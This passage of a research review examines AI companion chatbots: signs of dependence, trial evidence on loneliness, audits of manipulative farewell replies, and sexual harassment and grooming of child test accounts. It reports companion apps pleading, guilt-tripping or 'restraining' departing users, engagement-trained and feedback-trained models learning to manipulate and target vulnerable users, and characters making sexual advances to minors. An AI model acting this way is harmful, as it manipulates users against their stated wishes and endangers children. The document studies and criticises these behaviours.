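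| Sign | Best source | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the chatbot make important personal decisions | Messages | The user also asks friends and weighs their advice |
| Says that no person understands them as well | Messages | A line in a romantic story |
| Panics or grieves when the chatbot changes or goes offline | Messages | Ordinary annoyance at a fault |
| Uses it more and more to manage feelings | Messages over several weeks | A temporary crisis, such as a bereavement |
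| Talks for longer and later at night | Usage data | Shift work or travel |
| Repeatedly deletes the app and returns | Usage data | A new phone or a lack of storage |
| Loses sleep and is tired the next day | Questions to the user | Insomnia with another cause |
| Has tried to cut down and failed | Questions to the user | A half-hearted resolution |
| Neglects work, school or friends | Questions to the user | Illness or depression that began earlier |
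| Hides the extent of their use | Questions to the user | A wish for privacy, or fear of ridicule |

Usage data can help an operator decide what to ask users. Timestamps may show that someone was chatting at 3 a.m. every night for a month, but the operator would have to ask whether that person was getting enough sleep. The ten statements that Suh and colleagues used are short enough for an app to offer as an occasional check-in. Some people who hide their use from their families will also hide it from the company, especially if they expect to lose access if they answer honestly.

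## Effects on loneliness and human contact

People who use chatbots as friends tend to be lonelier than others, and there are two possible explanations. Lonely people may be more likely to seek company from a chatbot (selection), or time with a chatbot may replace time with people and leave the user lonelier (displacement). Many users, however, say that their companion makes them feel less alone (relief). All three can be true of the same person. For example, someone may open Replika because they are lonely, feel better for an hour, and then turn down an invitation to see friends.

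Researchers can test these accounts because they predict different things. If companions relieve loneliness, people assigned to use one should end up less lonely than people assigned to do something else. If companions displace human contact, people assigned to use one should see others less, and people who give up chatbots should see others more. If selection fully explains the link between chatbot use and loneliness, random assignment should make no difference to loneliness or human contact, and loneliness should come before heavy chatbot use.

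### Relief after a conversation

The evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness is strongest for the minutes after a chat. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt before and after talking to a chatbot. According to the summary of results in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), a companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-focused assistant did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard.

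In one of the experiments, which lasted a week, loneliness fell after each daily session and was lower than in a control group on most days. It also declined gradually over the week in both groups, so that decline can't be attributed to the chatbot. The researchers suggest that participants may have found the daily check-ins caring. They analysed only people who completed all seven days, which could exaggerate the benefit if people who got nothing from the chatbot were more likely to drop out.

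### Trials lasting several weeks

The relief does not seem to lead to lasting change. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (a scale covering belonging and satisfaction with relationships), or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

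The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support on day 7 (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and day 14, but not on day 21. This may be good or bad, since people who want company might call a friend or open the app again. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to believe that it had improved their relationships, but their scores on the social health scale showed no matching pattern. This is a reason for caution about users' own accounts of the benefits.

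A trial of this size can miss small effects. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, it had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 0.45 standard deviations or more.

UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a second trial, in which researchers assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know, some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to be a caring friend, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted a person were less lonely afterwards. Sam improved students' mood more than journaling did and expressed more empathy than the human partners, but was no better than journaling at reducing loneliness.

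The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, and students were more likely to reciprocate with a person than with Sam. De Freitas offers other possible explanations for the result. The human pairs had briefly met face to face beforehand, and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier chats. A fellow student can also introduce someone to other people, which may matter most in the first term at university.

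One trial, reported in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), found a small lasting benefit. Loneliness fell over the semester among all the students, but slightly faster among those given a wellness app (β = −0.03, p = 0.038). The app was designed to improve wellbeing, so the result is weak evidence about companion apps designed to keep people talking.

### Trials that changed how the chatbot behaved

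In the best-known trial, researchers from OpenAI and MIT asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

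In the same trial, participants who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not randomise the amount of use. Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026) caution in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* that these findings do not establish that the intervention caused the outcomes. For example, someone whose flatmate moved out during the study would have had more free evenings for ChatGPT and more reason to feel lonely. The trial also can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one, because every participant used one.

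In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT also studied ordinary ChatGPT use, running automatic classifiers over more than three million conversations and surveying more than 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and very heavy users reported more signs of dependence. The link between heavy use and dependence is again a correlation. But if emotional use is concentrated in a few people, a trial that averages over hundreds of ordinary users could miss a serious effect on them.

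*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that varied how much a chatbot tried to befriend the user. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

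Warmer chatbots made people more attached but did not measurably reduce their loneliness. On 100-point scales, people who used the warmer versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. On a combined measure of loneliness and social connection, the difference was only 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). A month of short chats with a warm chatbot rather than a cold one therefore probably changes loneliness by less than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction.

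The warm versions also lost much of their appeal. People at first found them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but only 4 points more by the twentieth conversation. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as a possible sign of developing dependence. They estimate about 4 extra cases for every 100 people given a warm version instead of a cold one. They measured "wanting" by sadness when conversations ended, which is well short of emotional overreliance.

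Sycophantic chatbots may make people less satisfied with their social contact without changing how much time they spend with others. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Participants in the chatbot groups discussed personal problems every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one (d = 0.20, a fifth of a standard deviation). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people (d = −0.03).

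A likely explanation is that friends seem less understanding in comparison with a sycophantic chatbot. People who used the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot, but this gap was only 0.13 points for people who used the sycophantic one. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (d = 0.18). These comparisons are with a neutral chatbot, so they measure the effect of sycophancy rather than the effect of using a chatbot at all.

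### Giving up chatbots

If chatbots displace human contact, people who stop using them should regain some of it. Zhao and colleagues found this when they paid ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. The two-week group reported more frequent in-person contact (β = 0.18), more social support (β = 0.10) and less loneliness than the one-day group. Their loneliness was still lower two weeks after they could use AI again (β = −0.16).

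These effects are small. The main result for loneliness, a fall of 0.10 standard deviations, would move a person in the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. General wellbeing did not change significantly. Dropout is also a concern, because 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with only 74% of the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but no adjustment can fully make up for missing answers. Participants also knew which group they were in, and some may have expected a break from AI to improve their social lives.

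The users' explanations suggest that AI use can replace human contact in ways that have little to do with companionship. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT, and such small requests can turn into conversations. A fifth of the participants had never used AI for social purposes. Someone who spends every evening with Replika might respond differently to a break. They might call a friend, or they may have nobody to talk to.

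### Following users for a year

Longer studies can look for slow changes, but their participants choose how much to use a chatbot. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), 2,149 people took part and 979 answered every survey. At any one time, 26% to 30% were using chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

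Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, which is consistent with the selection account. People who increased their use also tended to feel more isolated at the next survey, which is consistent with displacement. The second result depended on a single question about isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, low connection still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted lower connection.

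In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that social connection is a stable part of how people see themselves and would change less over a few months than a feeling of isolation. That is plausible, but this result appeared on only one of the two measures, in an analysis its authors call exploratory. It is therefore weaker evidence than the result for selection, which appeared on both.

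In *Living with AI Companions* (September 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of the companion app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and to use it more for companionship and confide in it more. Initial use did not directly predict later well-being (β = −0.03, p = 0.51). People who were still heavily engaged a year later spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

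Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not take the second survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. People with higher well-being were less likely to return, and so were the heaviest users at the start, whose use is most likely to replace time with other people. The researchers corrected only for differences they could measure.

### What a mediation analysis can show

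Zhang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that lower human contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and well-being. They base this on a mediation analysis, the method with which Suh and colleagues compared indirect links between motives and problematic use. In simplified form, it fits two equations:

time with people = *d* × chatbot use + error

well-being = *c* × chatbot use + *b* × time with people + error

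The indirect association is *d* × *b*, and *c* is the remaining association. For intensity of use, *d* was −0.17 and *b* was about 0.14, so the indirect association was about −0.02. The remaining association was −0.06, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.07) but was more than twice as large as the indirect one. Human contact therefore accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the estimated total, so the word "mainly" seems too strong.

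Even a large indirect association would not establish cause. Suppose chatbots have no effect on anyone, but some hidden problem, such as an illness or a move to a new city, affects all three measures. Suppose also that this problem has a correlation of 0.3 with chatbot use, −0.6 with time spent with people and −0.25 with well-being. The two equations would then give a *d* of −0.18, a *b* of 0.14 and an indirect association of about −0.025, all very close to the real figures.

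The real analysis also adjusted for well-being at the start, which would remove the influence of long-standing problems but not of a problem that began during the year. The researchers measured time with people only in the second survey, together with current chatbot use and well-being. The analysis therefore cannot show whether users lost touch with friends before or after they began chatting more.

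Zhao and colleagues timed their measurements better, recording social contact one week into their trial and loneliness at the end. They also randomised the break from AI, but they could not randomise how much people socialised during it, so even in this trial the fall in loneliness is better established than the role of socialising in it.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from measuring different things over different periods.

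| Outcome | What happens | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness just after a chat | Falls | *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* |
| Loneliness after two to four weeks of short daily chats | Little or no change | Guingrich and Graziano; UBC Psychology; Kirk and colleagues |
| Satisfaction with other people after three weeks | Lower with a sycophantic chatbot than a neutral one | Ibrahim and colleagues |
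| In-person contact after giving up AI assistants | Rises slightly | Zhao and colleagues |
| Feeling isolated, over several months | Higher after an increase in use, but not shown to be caused by it | *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* |

A person can feel cared for by a chatbot and still be lonely. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those with an intimate bond. People with closer bonds felt more strongly that their need for closeness and belonging was met, but the groups differed only weakly in loneliness. Surveys that measure how connected a chatbot makes people feel will therefore give more favourable results than surveys that measure loneliness.

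The amount of use also matters. Most of the trials asked for five to ten minutes a day, whereas some Replika users spend hours on the app. The trials also recruited ordinary volunteers, many of whom would never have chosen to use a companion app. Their results are good evidence that a few weeks of light use does not much help or harm most people's social lives, but weak evidence about how a devoted user is affected after two years.

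It isn't clear whether lonelier people benefit more or less. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, found that people who used AI for company were less lonely, and that the difference was larger among those with fewer human ties. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. The two studies differ in age group, product and culture, and neither establishes cause. The Guangzhou survey also found that users who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier, so both studies are compatible with company helping some isolated people while dependence goes with loneliness.

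Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of AI companions and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism, social network size and problematic use were linked to it. These results support selection as an explanation, because those factors could easily cause heavy users to be lonelier on average even if the app has no effect.

Chatbots can also encourage people to talk to each other. In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it. Chatbot support may have a drawback for people who find company stressful. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* found that support from a chatbot predicted less loneliness later, but also more social anxiety, which in turn predicted more loneliness.

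There is good evidence that chatbots briefly relieve loneliness, and lonely people seem to seek them out. Chatbots could plausibly also displace human contact, but the only trial showing this mostly involved people who use ChatGPT for work and everyday tasks. For companion apps, the evidence of displacement is still only correlational.

### Signals of displacement

Displacement means losing time or closeness with other people. Chat logs alone can't show whether this has happened, because they record only the time spent with the chatbot. An extra hour a night on Character.AI may replace either television or dinner with friends.

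| Sign | Where an operator could find it | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sees fewer people in person | Questions to the user | Exams, illness or a new job |
| Enjoys other people's company less | Questions to the user | A quarrel or a period of low mood |
| Takes problems to the chatbot before anyone else | Questions to the user, sometimes messages | A subject too private for friends |
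| Turns down plans in order to keep chatting | Messages, if the user mentions it | An excuse to avoid an event they disliked |
| Mentions fewer people over several months | Messages over time | The chats have moved on to a story or hobby |
| Chats more in the evenings and at weekends | Usage data | Time that used to go to television |

Messages are an especially unreliable guide to users' social lives when users leave things out. A user may have a busy social life and never mention it to a chatbot, or talk constantly about friends they have not seen for a year. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their participants saw other people just as much but enjoyed it less, a change that even an accurate count of hours spent with others would not have shown.

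A companion app that occasionally asks users about dependence could also ask about social contact. Participants in the deactivation trial reported each day how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socialising, and an app could ask the same questions once a month. Comparing each user's answers with their earlier ones would avoid treating every quiet person as isolated. To find out whether the app caused a decline, the operator would need to run a randomised experiment. For example, it could give a randomly chosen half of its users a chatbot that encourages them to contact friends, then ask both halves how often they see other people.

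## Messages that discourage users from leaving

Researchers often have to guess whether a chatbot is acting against a user's wishes. This is much easier to judge after a goodbye, because the user has said they intend to leave and researchers can check whether the next reply accepts that. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School calls the farewell a "voluntary signal". A company that earns more from longer sessions can also use this signal to time its attempts to keep the user talking.

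### How often people say goodbye

Many people close an app without a word, so De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked how common farewells are. They searched three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye", "gtg" and "ttyl". At least one appeared in:

- 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot
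- 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a companion app focused on wellbeing
- 11.8% of 2,198 conversations with a GPT-4 companion from an earlier experiment on loneliness

On some platforms, the search found a goodbye in more than half of the longest conversations. The researchers conclude that more engaged users are more likely to say goodbye. That is plausible, but they searched every message, so longer conversations also had more chances to contain a match.

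### The audit of six apps

De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular companion apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot. The researchers' software then sent a farewell from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time. No human user was trying to leave in any of these conversations, although the paper's abstract describes the 1,200 messages as "real farewells".

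Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. They agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of at least 0.91 for every app.

| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that being left will hurt it | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% |
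| Emotional pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out (FOMO) | Offers a reason to stay | "By the way I took a selfie today" | 15.5% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Writes as if the user needs its permission to go | "No, you're not going." | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on with the conversation | A new question about the earlier topic | 3.2% |

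The shares add up to 107%, so some replies must have combined two tactics.

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% |
| Replika | 62 | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The paper gives an overall figure of 37.4% in its results but 43% in its abstract. The 37.4% is 374 of the 1,000 replies from the first five apps and excludes Flourish. Each app counts equally regardless of how many people use it, so the figure is not an estimate of how often real users encounter these tactics.

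Some of the replies are mild, such as "You're leaving already?", which a friend might well say and few people would find manipulative. The two tactics that are hardest to excuse, emotional neglect and restraint, appeared in at most 13% of the 1,000 replies. That is still a lot after only four messages with a user. The audit recorded only one reply to each goodbye, so it doesn't show whether the chatbots stopped objecting when a user insisted on leaving.

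### What the tactics do to users

De Freitas and colleagues tested the effects in three experiments with 3,458 American adults (3,300 in their abstract). In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. Each person then sent a prewritten goodbye, and Jessie answered with either a polite farewell or one of five tactics from the audit (all except ignoring the goodbye). Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. They earned a little more for staying, but learned this only afterwards.

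| Jessie's reply | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Further words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 9.9 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 10.5 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 13.8 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 16.1 |
| FOMO | 3.60 | 98 | 17.4 |

All five tactics kept people talking longer than the polite farewell did. The paper's best-known result, that manipulative farewells increase engagement "by up to 14×", applies only to the number of messages and only to the FOMO reply, "before you go, I want to say one more thing". The 14× figure seems to be the increase divided by the comparison group's average, (3.60 − 0.23) / 0.23, or about 14.7.

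The ratio is so large because the comparison group sent only about one message for every four people. The FOMO reply added 3.4 messages and 82 seconds per person. If the comparison group had sent two messages each, the same increase would have been only 1.7 times the comparison group's total. The other four tactics added between 0.7 and 1.4 messages and less than a minute per person. These effects are real, but absolute numbers describe them better than the ratio does.

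The comparison also exaggerates the role of manipulation. The polite farewell closed the conversation, while the other replies gave people something to answer. Testing a third kind of reply, such as a friendly question about how the chat had gone, would have shown how much of the effect comes from inviting a response. Participants also said goodbye because the software prompted them to, and people with their own reason to leave may be harder to delay.

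Many people who kept writing were still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the person sent at least one more message. In 75.4% of them, the person said again that they were leaving, and in 42.8% the person was polite. After the chatbot, Jessie, "grabbed" one participant by the arm, the participant still offered to talk again after eight that evening. About a third of the people in the restraint group who kept writing objected, with replies such as "weirdo...".

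### Curiosity and anger

People's reasons for staying depended on the tactic. In every conversation the researchers read after the FOMO reply, the person wanted to know what Jessie was about to say. After all five tactics, anger was linked to sending more messages and writing more words, but not to staying longer, which is consistent with people sending a quick complaint and leaving. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra engagement.

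These explanations come from a mediation analysis of feelings that participants rated after the chat, so they have the same weakness as the analyses of loneliness and human contact. A second experiment gives stronger evidence about curiosity. The researchers randomly assigned 1,160 people to chat for 5 or 15 minutes and to receive either a neutral farewell or the FOMO reply. The FOMO reply raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment almost unchanged. It worked equally well after the short and the long chat. Users don't need to be attached to a chatbot for this tactic to work, although 15 minutes is too short to show how attachment would change the effect.

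In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye and a reply from a fictional app, then rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The average rating was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 74 after restraint, 70 after emotional neglect and 60 after pressure to respond. Ratings after premature exit (48) and FOMO (43) did not differ significantly from those after the neutral reply. The neutral reply was curt ("Okay. That's all for now"), which may have hidden a small effect. People's stated intentions are also a weak guide to whether they would delete an app.

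If the result holds, a company has little commercial reason to drop the tactic that keeps people longest. In Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas says people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. His own participants did rate the FOMO reply as more manipulative than the neutral one, but it did not put them off the app.

### Did anyone design this?

De Freitas and colleagues list the origin of these tactics as an open question. They lean towards deliberate design when they write that some platforms "actively exploit" farewells, and they treat the absence of manipulative replies from Flourish as a sign that a company's aims matter. Flourish produced none in 200 attempts, so its true rate is probably below about 1.5%, which shows that a companion app can avoid these tactics. But Flourish differs from the other apps in its characters, its purpose and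 perhaps its underlying model, and any of these differences could explain the result.

A language model could discourage users from leaving even if it has not been instructed to keep them talking, because models can learn manipulation by imitating novels and other training text, as *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out.

A companion's persona can make it more likely to discourage users from leaving, and on some apps users write the personas. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) examined the descriptions of 1,468 of the most popular characters on Character.AI. In 18%, the character had an unhealthy attachment, often to the user, with words such as "jealous", "obsessive" and "overprotective", compared with 9% in a random sample of 1,000 characters. A model that plays a possessive boyfriend well will object when the user leaves. The auditors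 chose popular characters on Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Talkie, so they may have encountered many possessive ones. But the persona can't be the whole explanation, since Replika offers a single companion rather than a library of other users' characters, and it still used the tactics in 31% of its replies.

Training for engagement could have the same effect. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that Chai's developer tested on its own app. The researchers trained a reward model on millions of chatbot replies, each labelled by what the user did next. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message and as not engaging if the conversation ended there. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message and sent the one with the highest score from the reward model.

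Under this rule, a gracious goodbye counts as a failure whenever the user then leaves, and a reply that provokes "wait, what is it?" counts as a success. Suppose 10% of a model's drafts at a farewell are clingy and the reward model always scores those highest. With four drafts per reply, the chatbot would send a clingy one 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴), although nobody had asked for one. In Chai's tests, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised user retention by more than 30%.

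Chai nevertheless had the lowest rate of the five apps that used the tactics. It may have changed its method by 2025, or the other apps may have optimised for engagement more aggressively. The audit does not show a simple link between this kind of training and messages that discourage users from leaving.

Training on user feedback can produce manipulation more generally. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that models trained to win approval from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to target those users and behaved well with everyone else. An audit that uses only one kind of simulated user could miss this behaviour.

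Farewell messages alone don't show that a company designed its chatbot to discourage users from leaving. An investigator would need the company's instructions to the model, its training rewards or its internal test results. But a company can be responsible for behaviour it never planned. A company that knows its chatbot pleads with departing users and doesn't stop it is choosing to keep that behaviour, particularly if it also profits from it. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) warns that chatbot behaviour that draws on people's drive to build relationships makes manipulative monetisation possible, and its participants described apps that limit how much they can chat.

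### What is known about lasting harm

No study has shown that these messages cause lasting harm, but researchers have not properly looked for it. The experiments followed people for at most ten minutes after a single goodbye. If the FOMO reply delayed someone by 82 seconds every day for a year, the total would be about eight hours, which would be only a nuisance. The effect might also fade as users learn that what the message offers is not very interesting. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation when they perceive manipulative intent.

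Average results from paid participants may not apply to the people most at risk. Messages that used guilt had no measurable effect on participants who had known Jessie for 15 minutes, but they could strongly affect someone who has talked to the same companion every night for two years, or who is already trying and failing to cut down. De Freitas and colleagues call for research on such users and on adolescents. After the first experiment, some participants discussed Jessie on Reddit, and one was reminded of a former partner who had threatened suicide if the relationship ended. For people with that kind of history, one message may be upsetting even if it doesn't keep them in the conversation longer.

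### A signal in two messages

An operator can spot a manipulative farewell from just the user's goodbye and the companion's reply, whereas most signs of dependence or displacement emerge over weeks.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes a broader test, which instructs a language model to look for "engagement hooks" anywhere in a conversation, such as cliffhangers, attempts to make the user feel guilty for being away, and phrases like "I'm always here for you". Many users of companion apps want to hear that last phrase, so a narrower test of whether the reply to a clear goodbye lets the user go suits these products better.

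| Chatbot's reply to a goodbye | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|
| Says that it will suffer if the user leaves | The user's character is leaving a scene, and the user is staying |
| Holds back news or a picture until the user answers | A useful reminder, such as an appointment the user asked it to mention |
| Asks why the user is going | Small talk, or concern about the user's safety |
| Describes blocking the door or holding the user | A scene that both sides had clearly agreed on |
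| Carries on as if the user had written nothing | The goodbye was a line in a story |

The signal will miss everyone who leaves without saying goodbye, as most people did in the three datasets. It also needs a firm exception for goodbyes that sound like suicide notes. The chatbot should treat these as a crisis and keep talking, even though the user has said they want to leave.

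## Sexual content, verbal abuse and risks to children

Some adults receive unwanted sexual or abusive messages from a companion. Children can also end up in sexual exchanges with one. Whether a sexual message to an adult is a problem depends on consent, but a sexual exchange with a child is unacceptable even if the child seemed willing. A companion may also play a coercive character, such as a lover who threatens the user. These characters are harder to judge because many adults choose them as fiction.

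### Where the messages come from

Some personas call for sexual behaviour. Character.AI offered a character named "Enticed Stepsister", and a model that plays her well will flirt with any user. Users write most of these personas. *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), an audit by the American parents' group ParentsTogether Action and the child-safety organisation Heat Initiative, puts the number of characters on the site at 18 million. At one minute each, checking them all would take one person about 150 years of full-time work. When the auditors published their own character, it went live immediately with no apparent review. The BBC found characters that impersonated two dead British teenagers, according to Fortune (2025).

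A model also tends to match the tone of a conversation, so a user who flirts will usually get flirtation back. A model trained on user feedback may also learn to offer sexual chat to someone who never flirted and only wanted a friend, if most people who give feedback enjoy it. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) raises this concern about Replika, whose developer said in 2021 that it had fine-tuned its model on user feedback.

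Operators often know a user's age only from the birth date entered at sign-up, which a child can falsify. Children may mention their real age in the chat, but the models handle this information badly. In the ParentsTogether audit, an 18-year-old boyfriend character described a 14-year-old as a year younger than himself. In another conversation, a therapist character asked the user's age, but the site's filter stopped the tester from typing "13".

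### What Replika users reported

Namvarpour and colleagues started with 154,315 English reviews of Replika, posted on the Google Play Store between September 2017 and October 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews and kept the 35,105 that a program classed as negative. GPT-3.5 then picked out 1,040 that seemed to complain of sexual harassment, defined as unwelcome sexual behaviour that makes a person feel offended, humiliated or intimidated. Human annotators rejected 240 of these, which left 800. One review could receive several codes.

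| Complaint | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent sexual behaviour | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted photos, sent or requested | 106 | 13.2% |
| Romantic or sexual messages used to sell a subscription | 93 | 11.6% |
| Safety measures that failed | 85 | 10.6% |
| Sexual behaviour very early in the relationship | 79 | 9.9% |
| Role-play that made the user uncomfortable | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

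Replika continued making sexual advances after many users wrote "no" or "stop", voted the replies down or mentioned a partner. Some users received advances even though they had set it to act as a friend or brother. One person who had paid for the "romantic partner" setting complained that the chatbot assaulted them in role-play, so choosing a romantic companion does not mean accepting everything it might do. Most reviewers described discomfort or disgust, but one reported panic attacks and sleepless nights.

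At least part of this was a product decision. Users described blurred intimate pictures that they had to pay to see, and a language model can't add a payment screen. The timing of the complaints also points to the company's choices. They surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars began sending selfies, and peaked in December, at 2.97% of that month's reviews, when the company introduced erotic selfies for male avatars. The peak came just before the press covered the story, so publicity probably didn't cause it. Complaints fell after the company restricted sexual role-play in early 2023.

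The 800 complaints make up 2.3% of the negative reviews analysed. Like forum posts, reviews can't show what share of users were affected. The method probably also missed some cases, because annotators checked the reviews that GPT-3.5 flagged but not the thousands it did not flag. Excluding long reviews to save money may have removed some of the most detailed accounts. Sexual misconduct also made up 16.3% of the harmful Replika excerpts that Zhang and colleagues collected from Reddit, so the behaviour appears in two separate sources, though both are old and self-selected.

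Researchers have paid less attention to verbal abuse. Diel and colleagues reviewed 32 conceptual works, three of which discussed research on chatbots that abuse users or encourage harm unprompted.

### Audits with child accounts

ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative tested Character.AI after the company introduced safety features for teenagers. Adult researchers opened five accounts for invented children aged 12 to 15. They registered each account with the child's age, except the 12-year-old's, which they registered as 13, the minimum the site allowed. For each child, they chose ten characters that would appeal to that child and had at least 5,000 previous interactions. They chatted with each of the 50 characters for 15 minutes, stating the child's age within the first five, and then continued with the 26 that could hold a real conversation.

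In about 50 hours they counted 669 harmful replies, or one every four and a half minutes:

- 296 involved grooming or sexual exploitation
- 173 involved emotional manipulation
- 98 involved violence, self-harm or other dangerous behaviour, including drug use
- 58 posed risks to mental health
- 44 involved racism or hate speech

Each harmful reply counted once, whatever its length. The broad definition of harmful covered sexual activity and requests to hide a relationship from parents, but also flirting, "excessive praise" and "mimicking human connection", which almost every companion does. ParentsTogether Action doesn't give the total number of replies, so readers can't calculate what share was harmful. It also doesn't report how well different researchers agreed.

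The worst examples would count as harmful under any definition. A character presented as a 34-year-old teacher swore a 12-year-old to secrecy and then confessed romantic feelings for her. A Doctor Who character told a 14-year-old that the two of them had once been in love, that he used to hit the child, and that he would not do it again. A pirate character called a 13-year-old weak and, after she described symptoms of depression, told her she would waste her life.

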